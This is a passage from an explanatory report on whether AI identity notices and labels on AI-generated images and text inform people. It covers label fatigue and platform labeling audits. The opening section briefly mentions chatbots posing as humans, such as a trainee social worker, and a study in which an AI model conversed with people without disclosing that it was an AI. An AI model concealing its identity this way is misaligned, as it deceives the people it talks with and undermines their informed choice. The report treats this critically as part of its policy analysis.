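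### What an identity notice can still do

An identity notice is most useful to people who would otherwise be deceived. It told customers in the 2019 sales experiment something that mattered to them, and it might do the same for people who get a call from a convincing AI voice or an online message from a chatbot posing as a trainee social worker. The notice may not help the many people who already know they are dealing with an AI, but it takes less than two seconds of their time.

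Another argument for the notice doesn't depend on changing behavior. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, warned in a 2023 report that "counterfeit people" threaten the agency and autonomy of real ones. People may reasonably want to know whether they are confiding in a person or a machine, even if they would say the same things to either. Ballot and colleagues respected something like a right to know in their experiment, even though its conversations were meant to correct false beliefs. They recruited only people who had agreed to take part in deceptive studies, instructed the model to admit that it was an AI if asked, and afterward told everyone the truth and offered to remove their data.

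A right to know justifies a clear notice at the start and a truthful answer to anyone who asks, which California's stalled 2025 bill would have required. It is a weaker reason for repeating the notice every three hours to someone who already knows. Supporters of reminders need evidence that the reminders do more good than harm.

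## Do labels on AI-generated content inform people, and do people stop noticing them?

People usually open a chatbot on purpose, but they come across AI-generated pictures while scrolling through other posts. They may miss the label on a picture, or notice it and later forget where the picture came from. People who know that AI made a picture may still believe the claim it illustrates, and people who doubt the claim may still share it. Researchers have measured whether people notice the label, know the picture's origin, believe the claim and act on it, and a label can succeed on one of these measures but fail on the next.

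### Noticing the label and knowing the origin

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults a real news article about protests in California. The article carried either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line underneath naming the source. Participants spent more than a minute and a half on the page on average, and were later asked whether the image was AI-generated.

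| Picture | Said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% |

The label raised recognition of the AI image by less than six percentage points. Participants had to answer yes or no, so those guessing would have been right about half the time. Some may have read the label but forgotten it, because the question came after they had left the article and decided whether to sign up for a newsletter.

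More people take in a notice when it is more prominent. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message arguing for a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, and 94.6 percent of that group believed the label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, nearly everyone recalled a card that stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds.

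Labels on social media are more like the line under Adena and colleagues' picture. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each participant a single post with a small banner below the image, and some said they had missed it at first. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that many participants had not noticed AI labels even on platforms that already used them.

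The European Commission tested its Article 50 icons with users. People recognized the basic icon more reliably when a word such as "modified" accompanied it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports that adding text improved results on every measure. It's hard to tell how well the icon works alone because CADE gives no figures. The icons are optional, so people may have to learn several designs.

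### How it was made, or whether it misleads

A process-based label, such as "AI-generated," describes how content was made. A harm-based label, such as "misleading" or "false," warns that the content may deceive. A true story with an AI illustration could be labeled "AI-generated" but not "misleading." An old war photograph that someone passes off as new deserves a harm-based label, even though it isn't AI-generated. Article 50 requires process-based labels.

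Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23, although the gap between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance. In the second, a label that combined both kinds of warning reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. People found the process-based labels more useful for understanding how the image was made.

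Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no such gap among 877 German Instagram users. An "AI-generated" label reduced people's belief that the event in a picture had really happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "misleading" label reduced it by 0.28. But the "misleading" label also mentioned that AI had generated the media, so the experiment doesn't show what a warning without that information would do.

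### Believing the claim

All the posts Wittenberg and colleagues tested were misleading, so any label that made people more suspicious would have looked successful. A fairer test would also include true claims illustrated with AI images and false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran that test with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 social media posts, six of each kind. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct ones, and a third saw some that were wrong. Here is how the two groups with labels compared with the control group:

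| Image | Claim | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

Labels helped slightly. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1 percent when it wasn't. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true, although it described only the image.

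To measure whether labels helped people tell truth from falsehood overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Participants were generally skeptical, and at their average level of skepticism, a score of 0.47 corresponds to accepting about 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones, and a score of 0.41 to about 40 and 25 percent. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but a label meant to protect people from misinformation should have raised the score.

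Labels on text have produced less consistent results. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. A closing line that credited the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy but hardly changed their support for it.

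Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label had no effect even on perceived accuracy. Their messages moved people's views by almost 10 points out of 100, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label described the author as an "expert" AI model, which sounds more like a recommendation than a warning and may explain part of the contrast with the British result. Both experiments suggest that people can know that AI wrote an argument, and even trust it a little less, but still be about as persuaded by it.

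In an experiment in China with 433 people, a red AI label made true science posts less credible and false ones more credible, possibly because readers thought of AI as objective. People in a pretest had found the false posts hard to believe, so the ratings of those posts had more room to rise than to fall. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that AI labels make people suspicious everywhere.

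### Acting on it

Labels have had the least effect on what people do. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the label "AI-generated" had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, or look for more information. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI, including "manipulated" and "false," did reduce people's willingness to share. The lack of effect on sharing matters if lawmakers expect "AI-generated" labels to slow the spread of fakes, but not if the labels are only meant to inform.

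Those were stated intentions, but Adena and colleagues measured what readers did when offered the news outlet's weekly newsletter. In each group, between 36.5 and 39.3 percent signed up, and neither the AI image nor the label made a significant difference. The study was large enough to rule out a large average effect, but not one of a few percentage points.

People who believed the picture was AI-generated were much less likely to sign up, whether or not they were right. Adena and colleagues conclude that readers punish an outlet when they think it uses AI images. But the experiment didn't randomly assign that belief, and readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its picture. A further analysis that used only the extra suspicion created by the label found lower ratings of the outlet's quality but no clear effect on sign-ups.

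### Trusting what has no label

The implied authenticity effect is the tendency to assume unlabeled content is genuine because other content is labeled. Psychologists had already found a similar problem with fact-checking, where putting warnings on some false headlines makes people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to look for this effect. Each person saw twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images. In the two groups with labels, only three of the six AI images were labeled. People in those groups rated the unlabeled pictures as slightly more authentic than the control group did. The difference was 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the labels' direct effect.

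Part of that increase is harmless, because many of the unlabeled pictures were real and deserved more trust. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabeled AI images, where it was about half as large. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two increases differ. It shows that labels affect how people judge unlabeled images, but gives only weak evidence that labels make people believe unlabeled fakes.

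Höltervennhoff and colleagues found stronger evidence of harm, but with human-made photographs. When labels were present, people were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with these photographs. Some may have assumed that the platform labeled everything false. Others may have been watching so closely for AI that they forgot about older tricks, such as a misleading caption on a real picture. Better detection of AI images wouldn't solve this problem, because an ordinary photograph should never get an AI label.

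Wrong labels mislead people in much the same way. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' third group, one in three posts was mislabeled, with some AI images missing a label and some real photographs carrying one. People in this group were more likely to believe both false claims with AI images and true ones than people who saw correct labels. They still relied on the labels even though many were wrong.

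People also could not judge the labels' accuracy. In the group where every label was correct, 67 percent thought they had noticed AI images without labels, and 49 percent thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled. The figures were only slightly higher in the group with real errors, at 72 and 53 percent. The questions may have encouraged people to report errors. Even so, 76 percent of people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

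### What platforms label in practice

How much the implied authenticity effect matters depends on how many AI images go unlabeled. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for terms related to AI and to public risks, such as "flood," "war" and "trump." Three of the researchers then used the European Commission's guidelines to identify deepfakes in a random sample of 500 posts.

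The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts sampled from searches on risky topics. Only 14 of them, or 33 percent, carried one of the platform's AI labels, added by either the platform or the creator. With so few cases, the true labeling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent. It may well be below 33 percent, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

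Creators who want to deceive people can leave out the label, and those acting for purely personal reasons have no duty under Article 50 to add one. Whether people see a label therefore depends largely on whether platforms detect machine-readable marks. To test this detection, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, uploaded them from an empty account on each platform, and checked for labels a day later.

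| | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test uploads labeled | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |
| Risky-topic posts with an AI label | 19% | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| AI labels visible without a click | 60% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Creators must label realistic AI content | Video and audio only | Yes | No | Yes |

The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Two of the files had only a visible watermark and no machine-readable mark. Excluding uploads of those files, the rate was 34 of 52, or 65 percent, so platforms failed to label about a third of the uploads that carried a mark their software could in principle have read. TikTok, for example, labeled neither of the two files from OpenAI's tools, although both carried several kinds of mark.

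This is still an improvement on an earlier test cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which used files from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In that test, YouTube labeled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14 percent. The two tests used different tools, so the comparison is rough. The new audit took place before the grace period for marking output from older AI systems ended, so coverage may since have improved further.

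Platforms also remove many of the marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's detection tools could still find. Metadata is stored alongside the picture in the file, so a platform can lose it when processing an upload, and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot, though a watermark in the pixels is harder to lose. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the posts it had labeled. If someone downloads a labeled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may have little to detect.

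### Labeling some, or labeling everything

Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of what patchy coverage costs. On their scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091, and seeing labels elsewhere raised that of unlabeled pictures by 0.019. If platforms label a share c of AI images, the average change across all AI images is

−0.091 × c + 0.019 × (1 − c)

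Labeling every AI image lowers their average perceived authenticity by 0.091, while labeling a third of them lowers it by 0.018. If fewer than about one in six were labeled, AI images would look more authentic on average. The calculation assumes that the effect on unlabeled pictures is the same however many images are labeled, but Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it only with half of the AI images labeled. The effect may be smaller when labels are rare and larger once people have come to rely on them.

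It also treats every AI image as equally likely to get a label. People who want to deceive have the most reason to remove the marks, so dangerous images will be overrepresented among the unlabeled ones. A platform could reach high coverage by labeling cartoons and advertisements and still miss fabricated war footage.

People would see labels far more often if platforms labeled more AI-generated content. In a 2025 audit that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the top posts for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI-generated material. If platforms labeled all of it, someone who looked at 200 such posts a day would see about 50 labels.

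People may respond less to labels the more often they see them, a decline known as label fatigue. The main reason to expect this is that many people learn to dismiss security warnings and cookie banners without reading them. But a cookie banner blocks the page until people click, which gives them a reason to dismiss it quickly. A content label doesn't interrupt anyone, so it is less annoying but also easier to overlook from the start. Content labels also appear on only some posts, so they can still single out a picture, unlike a banner that appears on every website, though they would lose that advantage if most posts had one.

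The experiments on AI labels described here provide very little evidence about fatigue, because each took place in one sitting. Their results can't show what a label does after a year of daily use. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant a single labeled post. They cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect with repetition, but couldn't test this themselves. Most participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment finished all 24 posts and the other questions in about ten minutes.

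People might respond less to labels over time because they have become less wary of AI, even if they still notice the labels. Wang and colleagues found that the label lowered an article's perceived accuracy less when people had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. If familiarity has a similar effect, people could keep reading labels for years but draw fewer conclusions from them. A long experiment would therefore have to ask people which posts had labels as well as which claims they believed.

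Platforms could limit repetition by showing labels only on realistic or consequential content. Instagram and YouTube already put some AI labels in the post's description, where people have to click to see them. Showing fewer visible labels leaves more AI images unmarked on screen, and viewers may not know that the platform labels only certain kinds.

Platforms could also label genuine photographs. YouTube has begun to show a "captured with a camera" notice when a video's metadata confirms it. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that, in research on fact-checking, adding "verified" labels to true headlines removed the extra trust that people had placed in unlabeled ones. But labeling genuine photographs would add more labels to the feed, and a genuine photograph can still illustrate a false claim.
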